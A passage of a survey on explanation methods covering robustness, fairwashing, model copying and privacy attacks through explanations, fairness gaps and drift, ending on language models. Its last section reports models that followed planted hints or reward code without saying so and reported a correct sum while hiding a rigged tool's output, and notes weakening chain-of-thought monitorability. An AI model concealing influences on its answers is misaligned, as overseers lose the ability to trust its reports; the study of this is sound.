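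*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing robustness measures because they largely ignore differences in the model's outputs. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) notes that a stable explanation map may also highlight a misleading region. Anyone who retrains a model for stability should therefore repeat the deletion and insertion tests on it.

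### Certified explanations

Smoothing an explanation does not require retraining the model. Dombrowski and colleagues note that methods such as SmoothGrad, which average explanations over noisy copies of an image, are harder to manipulate, though still not safe.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, turn averaging into a guarantee that works with any attribution method:

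1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image and compute a saliency map for each.
2. In each map, label the top-ranked pixels "important", for example the top half, and the rest "unimportant".
3. Keep a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that more than 75% of noisy copies would give it that label. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

No change to the image below a certain size can then alter the labels that were kept, with 99.9% confidence. The permitted size is

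$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

where σ is the strength of the noise, τ is the 75% threshold and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The guarantee covers only small changes. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, usually scaled from 0 to 1. On that scale, the guarantee covers changing about 650 values by one brightness step (1/255), or a single value by 0.10. Increasing the noise extends the guarantee but leaves more pixels undecided.

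Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five image classifiers, using 100 images. LRP and RISE gave the best balance of steadiness, faithfulness and pointing to the right part of an image. RISE covers random parts of an image and records the effect on the output. For the other methods that trace gradients back to the pixels, the procedure could certify almost nothing. With gradients computed at the network's last layer instead, it could certify many pixels, but they formed an almost constant grid that located the right object no better than chance. Each certificate requires computing 100 explanations instead of one, which takes a long time with a slow method.

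### Inputs that no real person would have

Shapley values are less sensitive to creases because they compare the patient with a baseline some distance away. In the model that takes the larger of age and pressure, with a baseline of zero for both, the first patient's Shapley values are 0.355 for age and 0.345 for pressure. The second patient's are 0.345 for age and 0.355 for pressure, so each value changes by only 0.01.

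SHAP and LIME have another weakness, which comes from the artificial inputs they generate. Suppose that 30% of a bank's customers are over 60, and that a quarter of all customers are retired, all of them over 60. If a program draws an age from one random customer and a retirement status from another, 17.5% of the combinations will be retired people aged 60 or under (0.25 × 0.70), though the bank has no such customers. The model's outputs for these combinations affect the explanation but no actual decision, so the bank could make the explanation look innocent without treating anyone differently. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with models that discriminated on real data while the LIME and SHAP explanations gave no sign of it.

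The obvious defence is to generate realistic inputs. Anani and colleagues cite several attempts to make the sampling for LIME and SHAP more robust, and a method that looks for tampering by detecting anomalies. Realistic sampling prevents the owner from tampering only to the extent that the sampler has learned which combinations of feature values occur, and learning this can take hours, as with the conditional Shapley values described earlier. Those values can also credit features that the model never receives, so an auditor who used them could wrongly accuse an honest bank of using a forbidden feature directly.

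### Fairwashing and how to audit a model

Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. The model's owner might choose a flattering explanation from several valid ones, or publish a simple substitute model that mostly agrees with the real one. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), researchers have proved that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

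Comparing how often a substitute model agrees with the real one for different groups can expose some cases of fairwashing. Suppose a substitute agrees with the bank's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants. If it agrees on 882 of 900 majority applicants (98%) but only 68 of 100 minority applicants (68%), it poorly represents how the bank treats the minority. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this check but adds that some difference is inevitable with an imperfect substitute, and that nobody can eliminate fairwashing in general.

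A better way to check for discrimination is to test the model's decisions directly. An auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in a protected attribute, and compare approval and error rates across groups to catch discrimination through related features such as postcode. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites work arguing that meaningful oversight requires at least being able to query the model, and notes that full access is often unrealistic. The auditor should also choose the test cases, because an owner allowed to publish its own dataset as proof of fairness can fool auditors with a biased sample (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025).

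An auditor with query access may also be testing a different model from the one the bank uses. To check, the auditor can pick past decisions at random, run the same applications through the test model and compare the results. If the two models disagree on 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 decisions has about a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

### What an explanation reveals about the model

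A linear model with 30 features has 30 weights and a constant. Its gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient explanation reveals them all, and the score that comes with it reveals the constant. Without explanations, recovering the model would take 31 queries if each returned a numerical score, and far more if each returned only "approved" or "rejected".

Shapley values can reveal the weights too. In the hospital's original linear score, age had a Shapley value of 0.20 for a 60-year-old, and the average age was 50. Dividing 0.20 by the 10-year difference gives the weight for age, 0.02.

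A neural network's gradient varies between regions, but each gradient describes the network's behaviour in one of them. Oksuz and colleagues report that Milli and colleagues trained a copy of a small network for reading handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient explanations, but needed 1,000 queries with outputs alone. On CIFAR-10, Miura and colleagues trained a copy to about 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries when they had gradients, compared with 20 million without. A company should still easily notice 2.5 million queries.

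Counterfactual explanations show where a model's decision changes, which helps both rejected applicants and people trying to copy the model. In one study, 1,000 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on about 93% of cases in a census dataset. Another study recovered decision trees exactly.

Adding simple noise to explanations is a weak defence against model copying. In one experiment cited by Oksuz and colleagues, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the copies by no more than 0.65 percentage points. Limiting the number of queries helps less as each explanation reveals more, and a copier can get around the limit by using several accounts. Counterfactuals generated with differential privacy, explained below, reduced copying almost to the level possible without counterfactuals and remained partly useful to applicants.

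### What an explanation reveals about people

If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a particular disease, anyone who learns that your record was in the training data also learns your diagnosis. Working out whether a model was trained on a given record is called membership inference. It works mainly because of overfitting, where a model fits its training records more closely than new ones.

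Explanations can expose the difference in a model's confidence between training records and new ones. Suppose a model computes a probability *p* by passing a weighted sum through the S-shaped logistic curve. Its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the weights. If the model is 99% sure about a training record and 80% sure about a similar new one, the factors are 0.0099 and 0.16, so the new record's gradient is about 16 times larger. The size of the gradient therefore reveals the model's confidence even if the service displays only a decision, though it adds nothing if the service already displays the probability.

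Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring marginal leakage, or how much better the same attack works with the explanation. In Ezzeddine and colleagues' study of brain recordings, counterfactual explanations raised the accuracy of membership inference from 58% to 77%. Other results do not separate the effect of explanations from that of a better attack. Liu and colleagues identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others, but a version of their attack without explanations also did much better than older methods.

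An attack's success at a low false-alarm rate matters more than its average accuracy, because an attacker may be content to identify a few people with near certainty. On data about home-equity loans, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance to a counterfactual to identify 5.13% of training records with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 1,000 members of the training data and 1,000 non-members, the attack would flag about 51 members and 10 non-members, so 84% of those flagged would be members. If there were 99,000 non-members instead, it would raise 990 false alarms, and only 5% of those flagged would be members. The danger is therefore greatest when an attacker already has a short list of likely members. In several of the tests on other data, the attack did little better than guessing.

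Using an interpretable model can increase privacy risk. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a study in which membership inference succeeded more often against decision trees and simplified substitute models than against black boxes.

A report can also expose someone who was never in the training data. If a stranger finds a patient's report with a Shapley value of 0.20 for age, and knows the model's weight for age (0.02) and the average age (50), they can calculate that the patient is 50 + 0.20/0.02 = 60 years old. Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values allow this exact recovery for linear regression. Luo and colleagues had partial success with more complex models, using explanations from commercial services. Duddu and Boutet found that explanations helped reveal race or sex even when the model didn't receive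 those features, because other features were correlated with them.

Rounding would help the patient a little. If the hospital reports 0.2 instead of 0.20, the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and the age anywhere from 57.5 to 62.5.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a program releases. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *S*, the program *M* must satisfy

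$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually train neural networks this way with DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence on each training step and then adds noise.

The definition also limits membership inference. An attack that wrongly flags a share *a* of non-members can correctly flag at most *e*^ε × *a* + δ of members. With 0.1% false alarms and δ = 0.00001, the limits are:

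| ε | Largest share of members an attack can identify |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | practically no limit |

An explanation computed only from a privately trained model has the same privacy guarantee as the model, because further calculation can't recover information that training removed. But SHAP also needs reference data, and if a hospital uses real patients' records for this, it has to protect them separately. Private training also doesn't protect a patient whose report a stranger finds, or stop anyone from copying the model.

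Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, compared private training with cheaper changes to the explanations of 15 methods. Where a method had settings, they searched for ones that leaked less. For the others, they capped extreme scores, set weak ones to zero and added noise. The table gives the share of training images that an attack identified at 0.1% false alarms, for a model that recognises traffic signs:

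| Explanation method | No defence | Altered explanations | Private training (ε = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 5.84% | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Integrated gradients | 43.52% | 15.88% | 0.39% |
| SHAP | 28.83% | 0.29% | 8.23% |
| LIME | 21.52% | 0.13% | 18.47% |

Neither defence was best for every method. Private training reduced the model's performance by 2.5% on traffic signs and by 8% and 10% on two other image collections. All three models had an ε of at least 8, so the formula guarantees almost nothing at this rate of false alarms. The low figures for gradients are therefore experimental results rather than guaranteed limits, and the high figure for LIME is consistent with the guarantee.

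Altering the explanations doesn't affect the model's accuracy, and Ben Hmida and colleagues report an average loss of usefulness of no more than 3.3%. However, they measured usefulness only by how little an explanation changes when the input does, so a blank heat map would get a perfect score. They also chose the random seeds on which the attack had worked best before the defence, which may exaggerate the improvement. On one of the other datasets, an older attack revealed more leakage for five of the seven methods they compared.

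Added noise also protects less if the service generates new noise for each request, because someone who asks for the same explanation 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise to a tenth. The service can prevent this by storing the first answer and reusing it, although slightly different inputs may get around that.

Protecting one of a model's outputs isn't enough if another is exposed. Liu and colleagues attacked a service that disguised its confidence scores but not its explanations. Given a random training image and a random new image, the attack still rated the training image as more likely to have been in the training data about 87% of the time.

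### Giving each person the explanation they need

A bank may be legally required to explain its decisions, so it can't solve these problems by withholding explanations. *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes resistance to privacy attacks, model accuracy and good explanations as competing aims. Pachl and colleagues recommend first deciding what each audience needs, then releasing no more than that.

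A rejected loan applicant may need only one counterfactual about their own case. If the income threshold is $52,340, the bank can say $53,000. Rounding up hides the exact threshold, and an applicant who follows the advice will still qualify if nothing else changes. Several counterfactuals would give the applicant more choice, but they would also help someone copying the model.

*From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025) describes companies that keep full documentation for engineers, summarise it for auditors and simplify it for consumers. Auditors need much more than a summary, because a summary written by the model's owner makes fairwashing possible. They should be able to query the model and, for high-stakes decisions, inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. Otherwise, a company could use security as an excuse to avoid scrutiny.

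Some models may not be worth keeping secret. If a bank publishes a simple scorecard, nobody needs to steal it, and customers can check their own results. The bank then only has to make sure that the scorecard doesn't reveal whose records the bank used to build it.

### Checks before release

A hospital or bank could run these checks before it gives anyone an explanation:

1. List everyone who will receive explanations, everything else they can obtain from the model, and every place where reports are stored. Include published substitute models.
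2. Search for small, realistic changes to the input that alter the explanation but not the output. Random noise is a useful start, but the search should also look for the worst case. If the model has a crease there, tell readers that the explanation could easily have been different.
3. Have an independent auditor test the model's decisions on cases the auditor has chosen, and compare the test copy with past decisions.
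4. Run a membership attack with and without explanations, and report how many members it finds at 0.1% false alarms. This takes at least 10,000 non-members, since 0.1% of 1,000 is a single person.
5. Train a copy of the model with and without explanations, using the same number of queries, and compare how often each copy agrees with the original.
6. Restrict access to stored reports, delete them when nobody needs them any longer, and sign them digitally so that readers can detect tampering. A signature doesn't show that the explanation was right when the owner signed it.
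7. After adding any defence, repeat the tests of faithfulness. If noise or rounding has changed which feature comes first, the explanation may be private but no longer true.

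## Checking whether explanations hold for other populations

An explanation that is accurate in the hospital that tested it may be wrong, or mean something else, in another hospital. What surveys call "generalisation" covers three separate questions:

- Are explanations equally accurate for every group of people?
- Do they stay accurate after a distribution shift, when the patients or the model change?
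- Do findings about one set of users apply to others?

The answers also depend on the reference population.

### Choosing the reference population

The hospital's 60-year-old patient has a systolic pressure of 150 and a risk score of 2.7. Suppose a second hospital uses the same formula, but its patients have a mean age of 70 instead of 50. The mean pressure is 130 in both hospitals.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
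|---|---|---|
| Patient's score | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average score | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Shapley value of age | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Shapley value of pressure | +0.20 | +0.20 |

Both columns are correct. The patient is older than average in the first hospital and younger than average in the second. The formula adds 0.02 for each year of age in both, so the minus sign doesn't mean that getting older lowers the score.

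The right reference population depends on the comparison the reader wants to make:

- A doctor who is deciding whom to see first on a ward needs a comparison with the other patients on that ward.
- A patient who asks why the hospital flagged them and not others needs a comparison with patients it didn't flag.
- A health authority that compares the two hospitals needs one reference population for both. Otherwise, it could mistake a difference in average age for a difference between the models.
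- An auditor who is looking for discrimination needs a reference population that includes every group.

Using a separate reference for each group would hide the difference between groups that the auditor is looking for. Suppose the hospital treats equal numbers of men and women, with a mean pressure of 135 for men and 125 for women. With the overall mean of 130 as the reference, pressure adds 0.05 to the average man's score and subtracts 0.05 from the average woman's. If the hospital compares men only with men and women only with women, both values become zero, although the model still gives men higher scores. Separate references are useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a woman's pressure is unusual for a woman.

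### Whether some groups get worse explanations

Suppose a model relies on something irrelevant, such as the name of the hospital. If its explanations reveal this for men but wrongly point to fever and heart rate for women, doctors will learn to distrust the model only when they treat men. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* to show how unequal explanations could lead to unequal care.

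Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such differences on four datasets. They used fidelity in the sense of how often the simple model built by an explanation method makes the same prediction as the black box. On each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which is a linear model that outputs probabilities. These are the average differences in LIME's fidelity between groups, in percentage points:

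| Data | Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults' income records | income above $50,000 | two sexes | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Law students | passing the bar exam | five races | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Intensive care | death | two sexes | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Defendants | reoffending | two races | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME fits a linear model, so it's not surprising that it copies a linear black box more evenly across groups. The study's summary gives 7% as the largest gap between groups. That is close to the largest values on some of the study's other measures, but far below the 20.6 points here.

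The worst-explained group can be the majority. In the income data, fidelity for the sex with the less faithful explanations was 6.9 points below the average. That is a third of the 20.6-point gap between the sexes, which implies that this group made up two thirds of the data and so must be the men. If the average fidelity were 86%, for example, it would be about 79% for men and nearly 100% for women. A supplier who reported only the average would hide this gap. Among the law students, fidelity for the worst-explained group was 21.4 points below the average.

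SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but this is weak evidence of its quality, because Shapley values reproduce every prediction by design. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to make them readable. LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations got shorter.

A substitute model can also misrepresent the original's fairness when its fidelity is equal across groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women. A simple substitute agrees with it on 90% of each group, but rejects 10% of men whom the model approves and approves 10% of women whom it rejects. The substitute approves 50% of both groups, so it makes the bank look fair even though the fidelity gap is zero. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the substitute misstates the gap in approval rates by the difference between the two groups' average errors, counting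 wrongful approvals as positive and wrongful rejections as negative. Here that is 10 − (−10) = 20 points, the whole gap. Testers should therefore report the direction of the errors in each group as well as their number.

Dai and colleagues tested six explanation methods on data about students, defendants and German borrowers. They measured fidelity in two ways, along with stability, repeatability and the number of features each explanation used. Of 162 comparisons between a majority and a minority group, 30 showed a statistically significant difference, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. But each comparison used only five results per group, from repeated random splits of the same data. These results aren't independent, so the tests probably overstate the significance.

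SHAP was among the worst methods in this study, with significant differences in 8 of its 27 comparisons, while LIME had 3. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Dai and colleagues checked whether SHAP had picked the right features, not whether its values added up to the prediction. They conclude that differences are more likely with complex models, but the counts hardly support this, with significant differences in 15 of 72 comparisons for neural networks and 15 of 90 for logistic regression. The differences did tend to be larger for neural networks.

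The same problem can occur with images. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a 2023 study in which GradCAM's heat maps were more diffuse for men and matched the relevant features less well.

Small samples can produce large gaps between groups by chance. Suppose explanations agree with the model for exactly 90% of the people in each of eight groups, and a tester samples 100 people from each. The highest and lowest measured agreement rates would still differ by about 8.5 percentage points on average.

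### What causes the gaps and what reduces them

Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, simulated 20,000 people in two groups to find out why LIME copies a model better for one group than for the other. They varied one possible cause at a time. For neural networks, the largest gaps were:

| Cause | Largest gap in fidelity (percentage points) |
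|---|---|
| A feature affects the outcome differently in the two groups | 27.6 |
| The training data lack part of one group's range | about 4.5 |
| One group is small | 1.6 |
| The model lacks a feature that affects the outcome | 1.6 |

If this pattern holds in practice, collecting more records from a minority won't always help. A hospital may have plenty of records from both sexes and still have a large gap, because blood pressure predicts the disease in men but barely does in women. On the income data, LIME's fidelity differed between the sexes by 4.6 to 7.8 points even after the researchers balanced the number of men and women.

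In the simulations, removing group membership from the model's inputs widened the gaps in explanation quality between groups when membership directly affected the outcome, and narrowed them when it didn't. A hospital that removes sex from its model to be fair could therefore make its explanations less equal.

Balagopalan and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the gaps between groups. For LIME, they fitted the simple model once, gave more weight to the altered copies on which it disagreed with the black box, and fitted it again. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, though gaps of one or two points remained. For small decision trees that imitate the whole model, they repeated records from minorities until the groups were equal in size. This made little difference on most datasets and widened the gap in one case.

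They also trained fairer black boxes. On the law-school data, this cut the average gap for decision trees from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the new model predicted that more than 99% of students would pass. An explanation method can easily copy a model that almost always gives the same answer, so the smaller gap isn't much of an achievement.

Another repair is to train the model and its explanations together. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) used social media posts in which people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. They scored explanations from 0 to 1 by how well the highlighted words matched the marked ones, and compared posts about eight groups, such as women, refugees and Jews. For RoBERTa, a neural network that reads text, the gap between the best- and worst-scoring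 groups was 0.06. It fell to 0.03 when they trained the network to predict the marked words and made it harder to tell from its internal activity which group a post was about. Most of the drop came from making the group harder to identify.

This is promising for content moderators, but it measures agreement with people, which Talukdar and colleagues distinguish from faithfulness. Some of their figures are also inconsistent. They report a gap of 0.08 for another network, BERT, although its best and worst groups are 0.11 apart.

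### When the patients or the model change

An explanation can become outdated even if it was correct when the hospital produced it. Suppose the first hospital explains the same patient's score again a few years later, still using an age of 60. The value for age depends on what has changed and how the hospital has responded:

| What has changed | What the hospital does | Shapley value of age |
|---|---|---|
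| nothing | nothing | 0.20 |
| the mean age has risen to 55 | updates the reference population | 0.10 |
| age has become a stronger risk factor | retrains the model, which raises the weight to 0.03 | 0.30 |
| age has become a stronger risk factor | nothing | 0.20 |

The last case is the most dangerous because the explanation is still faithful to the model, but the model is out of date. Monitoring the explanations would not reveal this, so the hospital would have to compare the model's predictions with what later happened to patients. In the second row, the value has halved although the model works as before, so an alarm based on Shapley values would go off unnecessarily.

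Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, points out that most explanation methods assume a fixed model and fixed data. The simplest way to adapt them to changing models or data is to repeat the explanation at intervals and compare the results, but this shows that something has changed but not why.

Stefanowski's group has tried two ways of tracking the changes. One measures how far prototypes, which are typical cases that represent a model's predictions, move over time. In experiments on artificial and real data, these measurements helped to detect drift, meaning a change over time in the data or in how they relate to the outcome. The other tracks counterfactual explanations for groups of similar people. Each group gets the same advice, which the researchers treat as an arrow from the group's current position towards a better outcome.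 If the arrow changes direction, the model's decision boundary has probably moved.

They compare arrows by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical. If the advice for one group changes from "lower your pressure by 10 points" to "lower it by 20", the cosine is still 1 even though the advice is twice as demanding, so a hospital using this method should also compare the arrows' lengths. The researchers combine the arrows with data statistics and the model's accuracy, and found this more informative than any of the three alone. Stefanowski adds that existing quality measures evaluate explanations at a single moment, and considers evaluation over time one of the hardest open problems.

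### Advice that survives a new model

Counterfactual explanations are especially fragile because people need time to act on them. Suppose the hospital advises its patient to lower their blood pressure from 150 to 140, which would bring the score down to the threshold of 2.6 and remove the flag. A year later the patient is 61, so their score is 1.22 + 1.40 = 2.62 and the hospital flags them again, even though they followed the advice and the model hasn't changed.

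Retraining can have the same effect. Most counterfactual methods look for the smallest sufficient change, which puts people right next to the decision boundary, where a slight shift in the model is enough to undo the result. Advice that still works after such shifts is known as robust recourse. One way to find it is to require that the advice work for every model the hospital might plausibly adopt:

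$$\min_{x'} \ \text{cost}(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{w \in W} \ w \cdot x' \le 2.6$$

Here *x* is the patient's current data, *x′* is the target and *W* is the set of plausible weights. Suppose the weight for age could rise from 0.02 to 0.021 and the weight for pressure from 0.01 to 0.011. In the worst case, age alone contributes 0.021 × 60 = 1.26, which leaves 1.34 for pressure. The patient's pressure would have to fall to 1.34/0.011 ≈ 121, a drop of 29 points instead of 10. Robust advice can therefore be much harder to follow, and if *W* is too broad, there may be no realistic advice to give.

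A less demanding approximation is to train several models on different random samples of the records and give only advice that works for all of the models. This accounts for chance differences between samples, but not for a real change in the disease or the economy.

A bank can also promise an applicant that it will apply today's rule if they reach the target within, say, six months. The applicant then doesn't need a safety margin, and the bank bears the risk that its rule has become outdated. This would make no sense for a hospital, because a flag should reflect the best current estimate of a patient's risk.

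Stefanowski describes a method that could help choose between easy and robust advice. It collects counterfactuals from several algorithms and discards any that another beats on at least one criterion and at least matches on the rest. It then picks the remaining one closest to an imaginary ideal that is best on every criterion. Robustness could be one of the criteria, along with the size of the change and how realistic it is.

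### Models built on adults and used on children

A model can go wrong when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data, as can happen in paediatrics. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric*, a commentary without new data, Salih, Menegaz and colleagues (2024) explain that researchers have few records of children and may therefore be tempted to adapt models trained on adults. Many diseases differ between children and adults. Asthma, for example, is more common in boys than in girls, but more common in women than in men. Its severity is associated with obesity and smoking in adults, and with factors such as ethnicity and deprivation in children.

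Suppose a doctor uses the hospital's adult formula for an eight-year-old with a systolic pressure of 130, which is far too high at that age. The score is 0.16 + 1.30 = 1.46, well below the threshold of 2.6. The child's pressure gets a Shapley value of zero when the baseline is adults, whose mean pressure is also 130. The explanation is faithful and stable, but the doctor could conclude from it that the child's blood pressure is not unusual.

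The hospital could compare the child with other children instead. If their mean pressure is 100, pressure gets a value of +0.30, which correctly shows that it is high. But changing the reference population doesn't change the model, so the score is still 1.46 and the hospital still doesn't flag the child.

Salih and colleagues recommend training, testing and validating such models on children. They also want researchers to report the age range, ethnicity and social background of their samples, so that readers can judge whether an explanation applies to their own patients. They say most paediatric studies train and test a model on a single group of patients from one population, which can't show whether its explanations hold elsewhere.

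Children and their parents may need different explanations. In the UK, for instance, some children under 16 can consent to their own treatment if they understand it well enough, but a chart designed for doctors may not help them understand it.

### Who takes part in user studies

Even if an explanation is accurate for every patient, some people may understand it less well than others. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. In 88% of them, the researchers gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 152 papers that claimed to study lay people, 107 gave no indication that the researchers had asked whether participants had a technical background.

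In a second review, Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, looked at where participants came from. It covers 206 papers from the same literature search, so the two reviews aren't independent evidence. Almost half of the papers didn't mention a country or region. Of the 107 that did:

- 87 had participants only from Western, rich and democratic countries, which have about 12% of the world's population
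- 9 had participants only from other countries
- 11 had both

In 75 of these 107 papers, the researchers drew conclusions about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had only Western participants. Of 34 literature reviews of the field, only two mentioned the importance of reporting where participants came from, and only one warned about generalising too far.

These figures partly reflect writing style, because a paper counted as overgeneralising if it contained even one sentence such as "users prefer short explanations". Peters and Carman found no significant link between broad conclusions and larger samples, but a link appeared when they excluded papers that hadn't been peer reviewed. In any case, a larger sample isn't necessarily more diverse. Studying 2,000 Americans instead of 200 gives better evidence about Americans, but not about people in India.

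Peters and Carman suspect that cultural differences affect how people respond to AI explanations. They cite psychological studies in which Americans tended to explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and character, while participants in countries such as India, Korea and China referred more to social roles and circumstances. One learning app, for instance, told pupils that it "thinks" an exercise matches their level. Some pupils might prefer to hear that the exercise suited most users at their level.

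This is a reasonable hypothesis, but explaining why a nurse helps a patient is a different task from explaining a risk score, and a list of features doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs. The alternative wording also makes a new claim about other users, which someone would have to check. None of the 206 papers compared people's responses to the two kinds of explanation, so there is no direct evidence either way.

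The most closely related evidence concerns chatbots. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) starts with a study of 1,100 people in ten countries, who answered in their own languages, and concludes that the risks of humanlike design depend on cultural context. The study didn't test explanations, but it shows that comparing populations this way is feasible.

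Differences within a country may matter as much. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people with varied experience of AI chose the best of several heat maps for photographs of animals. People who had used explanation methods before preferred a different method from those who hadn't, while respondents' other characteristics made no significant difference. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compared six styles of explanation in an experiment with lay people. Two widely recommended strategies, contrasting a decision with an alternative and giving only selected reasons, were not always better.

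### Generalising within one domain

Since explanations transfer so poorly, researchers could aim for ones that generalise within a single domain, such as medicine or driving. This fits Hussain and colleagues' view that explainability should be judged for a specific use or audience. A shared domain helps because, in medicine, for example, blood pressure means the same thing in every hospital, doctors have similar training, and researchers can agree on test cases with known answers.

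But a domain is often too broad. The two hospitals with different mean ages are both in medicine, and so are the adult formula and the eight-year-old. In finance, fraud investigators and loan officers need different kinds of explanation.

It seems more realistic to share methods and tests across a domain, but to treat each result as valid only for the population, task and users tested. Two hospitals can use the same deletion test and report layout, but each has to run the test on its own patients' data. Mathematical results don't need to be retested for each population. For example, the proof that Shapley values can't reliably predict the effect of changing a feature applies to banks as well as hospitals.

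### Checks for each population

A hospital could build these checks into its routine:

1. State the reference population in every explanation, with its date. "Age raised your score by 0.20 compared with the adults we treated in 2026, whose average age was 50" is clear, and a reader at another hospital can see that it doesn't apply there.
2. Run the tests of faithfulness and stability separately for each group, using the same reference population for all. Report the number of people in each group, the margin of error and the direction of the mistakes. To have a 90% chance of detecting a drop in fidelity from 90% to 85%, the hospital needs about 900 people in each of the two groups. If it has only 50 patients from a minority, it should say that it doesn't know.
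3. When a gap appears, look for the cause before choosing a repair. Check whether the model itself is less accurate for that group, whether the training data cover the group's full range and whether the features predict the outcome in the same way.
4. Decide in advance what triggers a new round of tests, such as a retrained model, new equipment, a different mix of patients or a fall in accuracy. Then explain the same set of past patients again, first with the old reference population and afterwards with the new one. Any change in the first round comes from the model, and any further change comes from the reference.
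5. Give counterfactual advice an expiry date, and check it against the current model before repeating it.
6. Before introducing the explanations in another country or profession, repeat the user study with people from there. Report where participants came from and what technical experience they had, and limit the conclusions to people like them.

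## Applying the same checks to explanations of language models

Suppose the hospital replaces its formula with a large language model that reads patients' notes and recommends whom to see first. A doctor who asks why it chose a particular patient could get three kinds of explanation:

- the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, called its chain of thought
- features that researchers find in the model's internal activity
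- a translation of that activity into ordinary text

The internal activity consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or part of a word). Nobody can read them directly. The written reasoning is easy to read, but it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

### Planting a hint to test written reasoning

Testers can't see everything that influences a language model's answer, but they can add an influence of their own and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

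1. Ask the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia.
3. Select the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning for those answers mentions the hint.

If a model switches its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions when given a hint, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 45 of those cases, the mention rate is 22.5%. But language models choose tokens partly at random, so some answers would have changed anyway. If asking again without the hint produces 20 such switches, the hint probably caused only about 180, and the rate is closer to 25%.

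In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Both models were built to reason at length before answering.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, for a random odd number. It always gave one. When they added a line of code rewarding even numbers to its instructions, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They call this behaviour brittle, so the example doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 leaves out such influences in general.

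A model can also answer correctly but give a wrong account of how it got the answer. In another of their tests, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum and told it to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. A user would naturally assume that 491 came from the tool.

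The hint test covers only the influences that testers think of planting. A chain of thought that mentions every planted hint could still omit another influence, such as the patient's postcode. A mention is also weak evidence that the hint affected the answer, since the model may copy the hint into its reasoning either way. Testers therefore look only at answers that changed when the hint was added.

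Rates measured on older models may also be too optimistic for current ones. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who read only the text will miss more of it.

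### Features found with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active units chosen from a very large set. If *h* is the list of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

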